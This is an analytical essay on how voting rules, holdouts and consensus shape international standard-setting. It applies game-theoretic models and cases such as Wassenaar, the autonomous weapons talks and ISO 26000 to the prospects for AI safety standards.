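*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, explains why people accept voting rules that are slower than letting one person decide. Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing a rule without knowing which decisions will come up or which side they will be on. The more people the rule requires to agree, the less harm this person can expect from decisions made against their wishes, and under unanimity there is none. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the rule becomes stricter, with a steep increase near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total of these two burdens. It could require 40% or 80% to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority.

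The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise steeply near unanimity because members stop being replaceable. If a committee of 45 needs 23 votes, its leaders can respond to a member's excessive demands by seeking someone else's vote. If it needs all 45, they have no alternative, so it is rational for every member to spend time bargaining hard. Requiring slightly less than unanimity can therefore save a lot of time. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where objections from 20% of the neighbouring property owners can block a change to how a piece of land may be used. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation will usually take it, because they cannot be sure that enough neighbours will join the protest. ISO's limit on negative votes works in much the same way.

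Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will insist on near-unanimity when a decision could do them severe harm. Their example is a change to property rights, but a government that regards frontier AI as a matter of national security would reason the same way. The harm also depends on whether the losers have to comply. Losing a vote on a voluntary test method does a country little harm, so the theory supports approving such a method by simple majority, as ISO and IEC already allow for a Publicly Available Specification. A binding limit on when a developer may release a model would need much wider agreement. A voluntary standard can also become binding after the vote if a law refers to it.

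Buchanan and Tullock argue that bargaining takes longer in groups whose members differ sharply, because the members know less about each other and are more stubborn. Reaching decisions under a rule close to unanimity therefore takes a lot of time and effort, but the members fear each other's decisions too much to accept a weaker rule. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such groups should decide fewer things collectively. The United States and China fit this description well, which is a reason to require their joint agreement on only a few questions.

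Buchanan and Tullock's argument is theoretical, and they measure neither cost. They also warn that it applies poorly when members can predict which side they will be on. A government choosing a voting rule for AI standards knows roughly how advanced its companies are, so it will probably choose the rule that suits them.

### How large a majority to require

*On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) models this trade-off with a committee that considers one randomly drawn proposal at a time and either accepts it or waits for another. Each proposal has a shared quality, which is the same for every member, plus a part that is good for some members and bad for others. A member votes yes if the proposal is better than what they expect to get by waiting. In a large committee, any proposal will suit somebody badly, so under unanimity the committee has to wait for a proposal whose shared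 quality is high enough to win over even the member it suits worst.

In their worked example, shared quality ranges from −1 to 3 and the personal part ranges from −1 to 1. With a large committee and patient members, their formulas give these average payoffs:

| Share of members who must agree | Average payoff per member | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.5 | The committee accepts poor proposals too soon |
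| One half | 3 | Almost nothing |
| Three quarters | 2.5 | Some costly delay |
| All | 2 | The most costly delay |

With a low threshold, members accept mediocre proposals because they fear that others will pass something worse. The best threshold here is one half only because a proposal is equally likely to suit a member well or badly. If most proposals suited most members, the best threshold would be higher.

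The case for majority voting assumes that the committee is large relative to its members' patience, and that members can only accept or reject each proposal as it stands. In a committee of fixed size whose members are extremely patient, unanimity is the best rule, because they lose almost nothing by waiting and end up with a proposal that suits everyone. Unanimity also came out best when Compte and Jehiel let members divide the gains from an agreement among themselves. Simcoe's model requires everyone to agree too, and its excess delay disappears if concessions are as good as cash. In both models, unanimity works badly when members have no good way to compensate each other.

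Real standards committees fall somewhere in between, because members write the proposals themselves and can change them to win votes, but cannot share out the benefits freely. The models therefore support some relaxation of unanimity for a large committee. They do not show that lowering ISO's threshold from three quarters to a half would save much time, and the payoffs in the table are too stylised to estimate the saving.

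### When the dispute is about safety

A safety standard creates some of the same rivalry as a compatibility standard. A developer whose own evaluation becomes the standard saves the cost of building a new one, and its models probably already do well on it. But AI companies would also argue about cost and liability. A test that takes a large company a week might delay a small one by months. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download cannot easily add safeguards later, so it would find a strict threshold harder to accept than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Courts may also treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company does, which would expose any company that fell short to lawsuits.

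In Simcoe's terms, all this raises omega, and so lengthens the delay. Safety standards can also violate an assumption of Farrell and Simcoe's model, that both firms prefer either standard to none. The assumption is reasonable for a plug or a file format, but a company that expects to lose more from a safety standard than it gains would rather have none. Firms in the model give way because waiting postpones a benefit. For a company that expects a net loss, waiting postpones the loss, so it never gives way. The formula for the length of the delay then no longer applies, because under unanimity there is no agreement unless someone compensates the company or a government threatens it with something worse.

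Progress on a safety standard could therefore be slow because members all want a standard but disagree about which one, and a neutral party with the casting vote could then help. It could also be slow because some members want no standard, and a coin toss between two drafts would not win them over. A majority vote could overrule these members if there were few enough, but it could not make them use a voluntary standard afterwards.

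Concessions are also a problem in safety disputes, because the easiest one to offer is a weaker requirement, and most of the people who bear the extra risk are not on the committee. In a dispute over compatibility, a company can instead offer cheap patent licences, which cost the public nothing. Simcoe's measure of efficiency counts only the members' payoffs, so a committee that quickly agreed on a weak test could count as a success. Governments can offer each other more than companies can, such as funding for testing laboratories or better trade terms. That could make concessions between them more efficient, although rivals may not trust each other to keep such promises.

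*Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) lists several ways to reduce delay: changing the voting rules or the patent policy, starting early, and including options in the standard. Starting early is appealing for AI because companies become more attached to their own methods as they invest in them. But a committee that starts early may guess wrong. Farrell and Simcoe's example is the internet's original address format, which allowed too few addresses. A poor AI evaluation should be easier to replace than an address format built into every device on the network, so starting early still seems worth the risk. For the most serious AI risks, however, it is already late to start early, since the leading developers have their own tests and thresholds.

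Settling a disagreement by including both options is less suitable for safety standards. When negotiators could not choose between two protocols for computer modems in the 1980s, they put both into the standard. This was acceptable to customers because a modem can support both. If a safety standard offered a choice of two tests, each developer would choose the one its models were more likely to pass.

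Shared alarm might speed up agreement more than any change to the rules. If a serious AI accident made every member more impatient for a standard, the war-of-attrition model implies that they would settle sooner, even with the same committee and voting rule. CEN and CENELEC's four-month procedure for safety emergencies relies on a similar effect. An accident would not hurry a company that still expected to lose from the standard, although it might change that expectation by making a harsher law more likely.

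The models also suggest that documents with less at stake should be easier to agree on. A report that describes existing tests without recommending any of them resembles the IETF documents that firms had little reason to fight over. A standard method for running a test creates some winners and losers. A risk threshold has the most at stake, because it can stop a company from selling its product. It also leaves less room for trading one point against another, because much of the argument is about a single question, how strict to be. Compte and Jehiel (2010) found in a second paper, *Bargaining and Majority Rules*, that when proposals vary along a single dimension, at most two members determine the outcome, whatever majority the rule requires. If a negotiation over a threshold works like this, a new voting rule would mainly change which one or two governments determine the outcome.

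## Holdouts: when one member can stop the rest

A holdout is a member that withholds agreement to stop a decision or to win concessions. Members also withhold agreement for other reasons. A sincere objector thinks the text is wrong and will accept it once someone fixes the fault or shows that there isn't one. A slow member may have no objection, but its ministry may not have read the draft or its delegates may be waiting for instructions. It would probably accept the text unchanged if given a few more weeks.

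A committee that misjudges whether a member is slow, has a real objection, or is holding out will respond badly. Concessions to a slow member are wasted, and concessions to a holdout may only bring another demand. Holdouts are hard to identify because they gain by looking like objectors or claiming to need more time. The best evidence is usually what a member does after a concession. An objector stops objecting once the text addresses its concern, whereas a holdout that wants no decision at all finds another fault. ISO's rule of ignoring negative votes without technical comments does little to screen out holdouts, since any government with a competent engineer can write a technical comment.

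### What a veto is worth

Suppose 30 countries would each gain 10 units from an agreement. If all 30 must sign, the last country to do so can ask the other 29 for concessions worth up to 290 units, the total they would lose if it refused. In a group of two, it could ask for 10 at most.

Every other country can make the same calculation. If each insists on getting 15, the demands add up to 450 but the agreement is worth only 300, so it fails even though every country would have gained from it. Adding members therefore raises both the reward for refusing and the chance that competing refusals will block the agreement.

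Urgency also increases the concessions a holdout can demand. If a year's delay does 2 units of harm to each country, the 29 willing countries would together give up as much as 58 units to avoid it, and twice that if the danger doubled. The holdout bears only its own share of the harm. As in the war of attrition, the member that minds waiting least has the advantage. Shared alarm makes the holdout impatient too, so the worst case is when the other members feel far more urgency than the holdout does. Some governments might want a rule on frontier models before the next generation arrives, while the government whose companies are building that generation is content to wait.

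### The odds of unanimity

Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group even if nobody bargains. If each of 30 members independently accepts a text with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95^30, or about 0.21. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would fail only if 11 or more members refused, which would happen about once in nine million attempts. Under ISO's limit of a quarter of votes against, it would fail if eight or more refused, which would happen about once in 12,000 attempts.

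The odds of unanimity fall quickly as a body grows. The table uses 45 members, the number participating in SC 42, and 128, the number of parties to the UN convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons.

| Members | Chance that all accept, if each is 95% likely to | If each is 99% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% |
| 128 | 0.1% | 28% |

Real bodies do better than this sum suggests. The ITU's alternative process, for example, has produced many Recommendations even though two governments can block one. The sum assumes that members accept or reject a text once, but in practice they amend it, trade support on different points, and try again. A government that stands alone also comes under pressure from its allies and may decide the point isn't worth the trouble.

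The calculation also assumes that members decide independently, and they often don't. If the 30 members form six blocs of five that always vote together, the chance of unanimity rises to 74%, because it depends on only six separate decisions instead of 30. But a text becomes more likely to fail under the two-thirds rule, because three blocs can now defeat it. That would happen about once in 450 attempts, which is still rare but far more often than if members decided independently.

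Finally, the calculation treats refusals as random, as if each country had a small chance of refusing. In the cases below, however, the members that refused had the most to lose from the rule, and everyone knew in advance who they were.

### Export controls after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that keeps common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Each member turns the lists into export rules under its own law. Changes to the lists or the membership require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can veto them, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024).

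The other members therefore cannot expel Russia without its consent. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia has little reason to leave because membership gives it status, helps it keep the group from turning against it, and lets it veto proposals that would harm its economic or security interests.

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has repeatedly used that veto to block the changes that mattered to it. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists quantum technology, advanced semiconductor tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as areas where members could not agree on new controls. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the export control groups still made incremental updates to their lists, and in 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement updated its guidelines on how companies should organise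 their compliance with export rules.

At first, the other members went around the veto separately. Seven EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted their own controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which says these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. EU law partly makes up for this by letting one member state require licences for goods on another's list. To support this, the Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

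A common EU list took longer. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported in May that EU ministers had committed to further work on writing into EU law the controls that Russia was blocking from formal adoption. On 8 September 2025 the Commission adopted an updated list, which covered risks on which EU members could agree unanimously but the export control groups could not (University of Liège, 2025). Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Similar British controls took effect in December 2025.

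The workaround succeeded, but the EU list came about three and a half years after the invasion, and the blockage continued. When the Commission announced its next update in September 2026, it again had to supplement the whole group's decisions with commitments that EU countries had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

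The willing countries could act without Russia because they and their allies make most of the advanced chip tools in question, so a control that Russia refuses to apply still covers nearly all of the supply. Parallel controls would have achieved much less if the main producer had refused.

### Autonomous weapons

The governments that oppose rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, include some of the main producers. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

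Governments talked for 13 years before they agreed to start developing rules. Their annual meeting in November 2018 ended with a decision to keep talking but no clear objective. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a campaign group, blamed a decision process that lets one or a few countries thwart the majority. At a review conference in December 2021, the parties to the treaty could not agree to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021), which also campaigns for a new treaty, blamed the major military powers.

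In 2023 the parties gave an expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report progress in the group. Most states came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a compromise in an old argument about how closely a person must supervise a weapon. But China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues conclude that such disputes looked technical but reflected each state's interest in how far the rules would reach. Objectors and holdouts are therefore hard to tell apart, because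 a state that disputes a definition may be raising a fair question and also protecting a weapons programme.

Outside the CCW, few states were opposed. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, calling on the CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". About 93% of the states recorded were in favour, close to the 95% in the example of 30 members. But Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

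The decisive meeting was the review conference of November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Seven countries, led in public by Brazil, had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. A clear majority backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. The text then changed as follows:

| When | Wording under discussion |
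|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
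| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, and both were gone by 3:30. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, and it would suggest that Russia was slow to decide rather than holding out. But Russia had been obstructing since Monday, and each concession led to another objection, which is how a holdout behaves. The majority was also the side in a hurry, because the expert group's mandate was about to end and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

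Løvold, whose organisation advocates for stricter law, considers the result a defeat that leaves Russia and the United States able to veto any binding rules in the CCW. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News was closer to Løvold's view and said efforts to set firm rules had run aground.

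The veto probably does not explain all 13 years. In September 2025 only 42 of the parties joined a statement saying they were ready to negotiate, and some others argued that existing law was sufficient. Governments that were not blocking anything also disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. India, Japan and Singapore favoured a narrower description than New Zealand, Panama or Britain. A majority vote in the early years might have started a negotiation with little agreement about its subject. By November 2026, though, most parties had a proposal they could support, and the consensus rule is the most direct explanation for why it was not adopted.

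### A deadlock without a veto

Holdouts can also block standards in bodies that vote. In the mid-2000s, an IEEE committee known as 802.15.3a was working on ultra-wideband radio, which sends data very fast over a few metres. A design needed about 75% of the vote, so a little over a quarter of the votes could stop it. Two groups of companies blocked each other, and the committee disbanded.

Suppose such a committee has 100 voters, with 60 behind one design and 40 behind the other. The larger camp needs 15 more votes from people whose employers have invested in the rival design. Each camp can hold out as effectively as a single government with a veto, and for longer, because its members share the blame for the delay. The tiny risk of failure in the example of 30 independent voters does not apply when the voters belong to two organised sides.

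A simple majority rule would have settled this vote, 60 to 40. The dispute might still have continued, since the losing companies could have sold products using their own design, leaving customers to choose between incompatible devices. The supermajority rule turned an existing commercial split into a formal deadlock.

For AI, the nearest parallel would be two groups of developers or governments with rival ways of testing models. If only the participating countries vote, 12 of them would be enough to stop an SC 42 draft. A bloc that size is easier to imagine than a single country willing to take the blame for blocking it, especially if several countries have reason to follow the United States or China.

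### The United States, China and AI

Most international agreements about AI itself have so far been declarations. Unlike in the cases above, a government that dislikes a declaration doesn't sign it, and the rest go ahead. In February 2025, 62 states, the African Union and the EU signed the final declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China signed, the United States and Britain did not, and Russia was not invited.

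Observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's preference for deregulation. Britain cited national security and "global governance" for its own refusal, which surprised many people because it had started the summit series in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. Some commentators thought Britain disliked the summits' shift away from safety, and others thought it was signalling support for Washington. The Future of Life Institute urged states not to sign because the text lacked an ambitious commitment on safety. A government may therefore decline to sign because it finds a text too strong, too weak or inconvenient.

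None of this stopped the declaration, which set out six broad priorities, such as wider access to AI and more international cooperation. It created no binding duties, so the United States had no decision to block, and its refusal was not holding out by the definition used here.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved the terms for its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance without any government forcing a vote. A month later the United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council and stayed away from its launch the next day. It argued that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse the technology. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying in February 2026, "We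 totally reject global governance of AI."

If the United States objects on principle to any worldwide authority over AI, concessions such as a softer threshold or a seat on the committee will not win it over, though they might persuade a government holding out for a better deal. The United States might still accept a technical agreement on how to run a test, with no authority attached.

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, say that 170 countries met with industry and civil society and found some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and they call on the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks. The participating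 governments have not adopted these recommendations. The next meeting is due in May 2027. The high attendance shows that many governments want to take part in the discussion, but it is weak evidence of what they would accept, because attending commits them to nothing.

China's support for global AI governance also calls for caution, because it has not yet had to accept an international rule that would stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. It signed in Paris, and in July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance based on cooperation between states. In November 2026, Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but Canada named no coordinating body or timetable in its account of the meeting. On autonomous weapons, where a rule might have required it to give something up, China abstained in the General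 Assembly and argued for the narrower definition.

The 2026 meetings did not bring the United States and China closer to a common position. Brookings titled its July briefing on them *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The United States openly rejects global governance and China endorses it in general terms, but nobody yet knows whether either would agree to a specific threshold. If a future agreement had to include both, each could veto rules aimed mainly at its own companies.

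### What weakens a holdout

How much a holdout can demand depends on what the others could gain without it. In the example of 30 countries, the other 29 would give as much as 290 because the holdout's refusal left them with nothing. If they could go ahead without it and gain 8 each, its signature would add only 2 for each of them, so they would give at most 58. If the holdout were the main producer of whatever they wanted to regulate, they might gain only 1 each by acting without it, and they would then give as much as 261.

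Russia's position at Wassenaar is close to the first situation. The United States and China are much closer to the second on frontier AI, because their companies build the leading models. A group without them could regulate what its own citizens use and buy, but could do little to stop a dangerous model from being trained or released elsewhere.

Access to a large market narrows that gap. Most of the major American developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, even though their government rejects global rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by January 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company had signed. The EU could write the code without American consent, and companies that want European customers have a reason to follow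 it. The standards authority that three American developers are planning would not need any government's consent either.

A possible vote has a similar effect, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle for a modest change to the text while it still can. ISO committees negotiate knowing that a vote is possible. But the threat has to be believable, and at the ITU, the chance of a vote at the four-yearly assembly is probably too distant to deter a government from blocking a text.

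In the weapons talks, the majority had alternatives to consensus but seemed unwilling to use them. The General Assembly could open negotiations by vote. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Yet a 2025 review by Bruun and colleagues found that most states still preferred the CCW and saw the discussions in New York as a supplement to it. Russia could reasonably expect the others to accept a weak text rather than walk out, and they did. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes growing interest in alternatives, including among regional groups in Latin America and Africa that have called for regulation. If some of those states began drafting elsewhere before 2028, Russia would have to weigh the risk of a treaty written without it.

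A holdout might not worry much that other states will go ahead without it. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join. A willing group can write a treaty without giving a holdout control over the text, but for weapons and frontier models, the holdout's own conduct is much of what the treaty is meant to change.

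## Weak compromises: does consensus produce the lowest common denominator?

The autonomous weapons talks produced a text weak enough for Russia to accept. If every consensus body worked this way, an AI safety standard would be only as strict as the committee's least willing member allowed, no matter how quickly it was written. Political scientists have a theory about when to expect this, but it has important exceptions.

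### The law of the least ambitious program

The political scientist Arild Underdal stated the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. He argued that action requiring agreement among all the significant parties "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out three assumptions behind the law: that international decisions usually need the consent of every state they apply to, that governments choose their positions by weighing the expected consequences, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or pressure could sometimes move a reluctant state. In 1998 he also narrowed the law to "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without. Even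 a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States.

Suppose five members are negotiating how strict a safety test should be, and there is currently no test, which counts as a strictness of 0. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is nearer its ideal. The member at 2 will accept at most 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. Consensus can therefore produce a strictness of at most 4. A majority vote would produce 6, because three members prefer 6 to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher.

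Where a consensus agreement ends up between 0 and 4 depends on who makes the final offer. The stricter members could push the member at 2 up to 4 if they made it. If the member at 2 made the final offer, it could hold the others to 2, because they would all prefer 2 to no test.

ISO's voting rule would also allow a strictness of 6 here. Only the member at 2 would vote against it, and blocking a standard takes more than a quarter of the votes, not one in five. If the member at 4 also wanted 2, the two could block 6 and hold the group to 4. So at ISO, the law applies only when reluctant members have more than a quarter of the votes.

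Bodies that are allowed to vote often decide by consensus instead. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes, in which the formal rules call for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but members decide that way in practice in 79%.

### How a consensus body can do better

Underdal's law covers cases where governments consider a measure "only on its own merits", but governments often consider other things too. In the 1980s, a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants needed unanimous approval, and Britain was the least willing to accept it. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions.

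Linking issues can also lead to stricter standards. For example, a government might accept a stricter AI test in return for better trade terms. A standards committee works on one document at a time, so it has much less to offer in return.

A third option is to give members different duties. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows that, for many problems, an agreement with more members must demand less of them only if they all have to adopt the same policy. In the example, the member at 2 could commit to 2 while the others committed to 6. The drawback for AI is that people everywhere can use a model that its developer tested only to level 2.

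The threat of a vote can move a reluctant member as well as a holdout. In the example, the member at 2 will accept 5 without a vote if it knows that the others will otherwise impose 6. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars because enough governments opposed the measure to block it. After the rule changed from unanimity to majority voting, agreement on an ambitious measure became possible, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors helped.

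The order of votes matters too. Suppose one member prefers a strict draft and the other a lax one, but both would rather have either draft than no standard. If they vote on the lax draft first, the member that prefers the strict one can reject it, knowing the other will then accept the strict draft. If they vote on the strict draft first, the lax one wins for the same reason.

The law also assumes that countries start without a common rule. Once a rule exists and stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, unanimity helps the member that most wants to keep it. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could in effect keep them in place by vetoing their removal. A strict international threshold for AI would have the same protection if it had no expiry date.

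That protection has a drawback in a fast-moving field, which Fritz Scharpf, another political scientist, called the joint-decision trap. The rule fits less well as circumstances change, but a single member that still likes it can block reform. A threshold written for today's models could become too weak for later ones, and a government whose companies were comfortable with it could stop the others from tightening it.

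### When the outvoted member leaves

Suppose the five members vote for a strictness of 6, and the member at 2 leaves and applies no test. If it hosts 40% of developers, the standard covers the remaining 60%, and strictness times coverage is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The weaker consensus standard scores higher, at 4 × 1 = 4, because everyone applies it. The two standards score the same if the member that leaves hosts one third of developers, since 6 × 2/3 = 4. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is well above that share.

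The result depends on what the reluctant member does after leaving and how much it demands if it stays. The last row of the table assumes that the other four members each host 15% of developers.

| Outcome | Strictness × coverage |
|---|---|
| Consensus at 4, the most the reluctant member will accept | 4.0 |
| Consensus at 2, the reluctant member's ideal | 2.0 |
| Majority vote for 6, and the reluctant member leaves and applies no test | 3.6 |
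| Majority vote for 6, and the reluctant member leaves but applies a test of 2 at home | 4.4 |
| Every member commits to its own ideal level | 4.7 |

This simplified measure assumes that a test twice as strict does twice as much good, and it counts every developer equally, though the one with the most capable model may matter more than ten others. Because it is an average, it also understates the harm of leaving 40% of developers untested if the main danger is one careless developer. But a test of strictness 4 might miss the danger altogether, and then it would not matter how many developers applied it. Developers might also move to the country that left, which would increase its share.

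Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, accepts Underdal's pessimism and recommends negotiating with fewer countries, chosen for their importance. This would make consensus easier to reach, but it would not help if an important country was reluctant.

A majority rule therefore works only if the members who lose a vote comply anyway. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, working paper 2003, journal article 2006) models when they would. A group of countries repeatedly decides whether to act together. Each country privately knows whether it would gain or lose from the action. The countries vote, and then each decides whether to take part. In the basic version of the model, the action works only if every country does. A country that would lose from the action can avoid that loss by refusing, but the others then stop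 cooperating with it, so it gives up its future gains.

Suppose joint action gives each of three countries a benefit of 10. It costs a supporter 5 and an opponent 15, and each country is equally likely to be either. If they act whenever at least two are in favour, each gains 1.25 per decision on average, twice as much as under unanimity. But an outvoted country loses 5 by complying, so it will comply only if its future gains are worth at least that much. This requires it to value each decision at least 80% as much as the one before. If it cares less about the future, majority voting breaks down, and unanimity is then the best available rule because it never requires a country to act against its own interests.

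Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve this problem. Countries would lose votes less often, but they would be just as tempted to defect when they did. Majority voting is easier to sustain if governments are stable, make many decisions together, tend to agree, or can compensate each other. Maggi and Morelli find that organisations handling both sensitive and technical questions can do best with unanimity on the sensitive ones and majority voting on the technical ones. For AI, this finding and Buchanan and Tullock's theory both favour majority votes on test methods but not on release thresholds. The United States and China make few joint decisions and often disagree, so a majority rule that bound both would be hard to sustain.

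Maggi and Morelli list ISO among the organisations that moved from unanimity to majority voting, which it did in the 1970s. They argue that cooperation can become more valuable as an organisation grows, making members less willing to defect. ISO also needs less compliance than their model assumes, because its members do not have to adopt the standards they vote on. The model also assumes, as Buchanan and Tullock do, that countries cannot predict which side of a vote they will be on, which is doubtful for frontier AI.

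### ISO 26000: advice from the start

Theory shows that consensus can weaken a text. To tell whether it weakened a particular one, we need to know whether the members gave up a stricter version or never intended to write one. ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility published in November 2010, looks like a weak compromise. It took five years to write, and by the last meeting the working group had 470 participants and observers from industry, trade unions, governments, consumer groups and campaign groups. They produced 106 pages of guidance that no organisation can be certified against.

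The order of events suggests that ISO 26000 was meant to be guidance from the start. Ward (2011), a participant, reports in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* that an advisory group recommended a guidance document in 2004, before drafting began. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2004) then ruled out third-party certification and required the drafters to use the verb "should" throughout. ISO (2006) repeated midway through the work that the standard would contain guidelines, unlike its certifiable standards on quality and environmental management. The working group therefore never had a certifiable draft to weaken. After publication, ISO and the international forum of accreditation bodies agreed that there would be no accredited certification, according to ANSI's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010).

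ISO had good reasons for choosing guidance. The advisory group thought that setting social obligations was a matter for governments, that ISO had no authority to do it, and that harmonising what organisations should commit to was not feasible. Castka (2011), who considered how certification affects the uptake of such standards, also preferred guidance. But many in industry also feared that campaigners would use a standard on corporate responsibility against them. According to Ward, the advisory group responded by broadening the subject from "corporate social responsibility" to "social responsibility", which applies to every kind of organisation. The compromise therefore came when ISO was deciding what kind of document to write.

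Bargaining did weaken the text in at least one place. An advanced draft included sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. Many national delegations objected that this conflicted with religion, national laws and local culture. Of the 78 votes on the draft, 18 were against, and two more votes against would have forced another draft. Iran, Libya and six Gulf states cast eight of the 18. Negotiators replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships", and all six Gulf states then voted for the standard, which passed with 93% in favour. The United States and India still voted against it.

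The lowest-common-denominator effect occurred here even though no country had a veto. The objectors won the change because they were close to the quarter of the votes needed to block.

### The AI standards that Europe found insufficient

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why the existing ISO/IEC standards on AI would not be enough to support the law. They tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A bank could manage the risk to its own objectives by insuring itself against lawsuits over an unfair lending system, but this would do nothing for the people it refused loans. The JRC also pointed out that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of compliance.

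The standards also differ in how much they let companies decide. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the European draft on quality management, which the Commission requested because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act. The international standard lets a company select from a list of controls, but the European one may not leave such choices to the provider. In the European draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act.

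The JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that international standards already covered part of what the Act would require, and its 2024 brief recommends reusing some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. However, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the European committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context.

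A difference in purpose explains most of this gap. ISO and IEC did not write their standards to implement a European law, and neither the JRC nor Leon Smith describes a stricter international draft that members weakened. But the choice of purpose may have been a compromise. Countries that disagree about fundamental rights can still agree on how a company should organise its risk management. The ISO 26000 advisory group openly took this approach when it told ISO to avoid issues that only politics could resolve. A worldwide committee on frontier AI could also reach consensus by choosing a modest subject. Comparing its successive drafts would not reveal that compromise, because no one would have had to weaken a draft.

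### Requiring a process instead of a limit

A committee that cannot agree on a limit can often agree on a process. A limit would forbid a developer from releasing a model that scored above a set level on a test of dangerous capabilities. A process standard would require the developer to choose its own level, justify it, test the model against it and record who made the decision. All five members in the example could accept a process standard because each could keep its preferred level.

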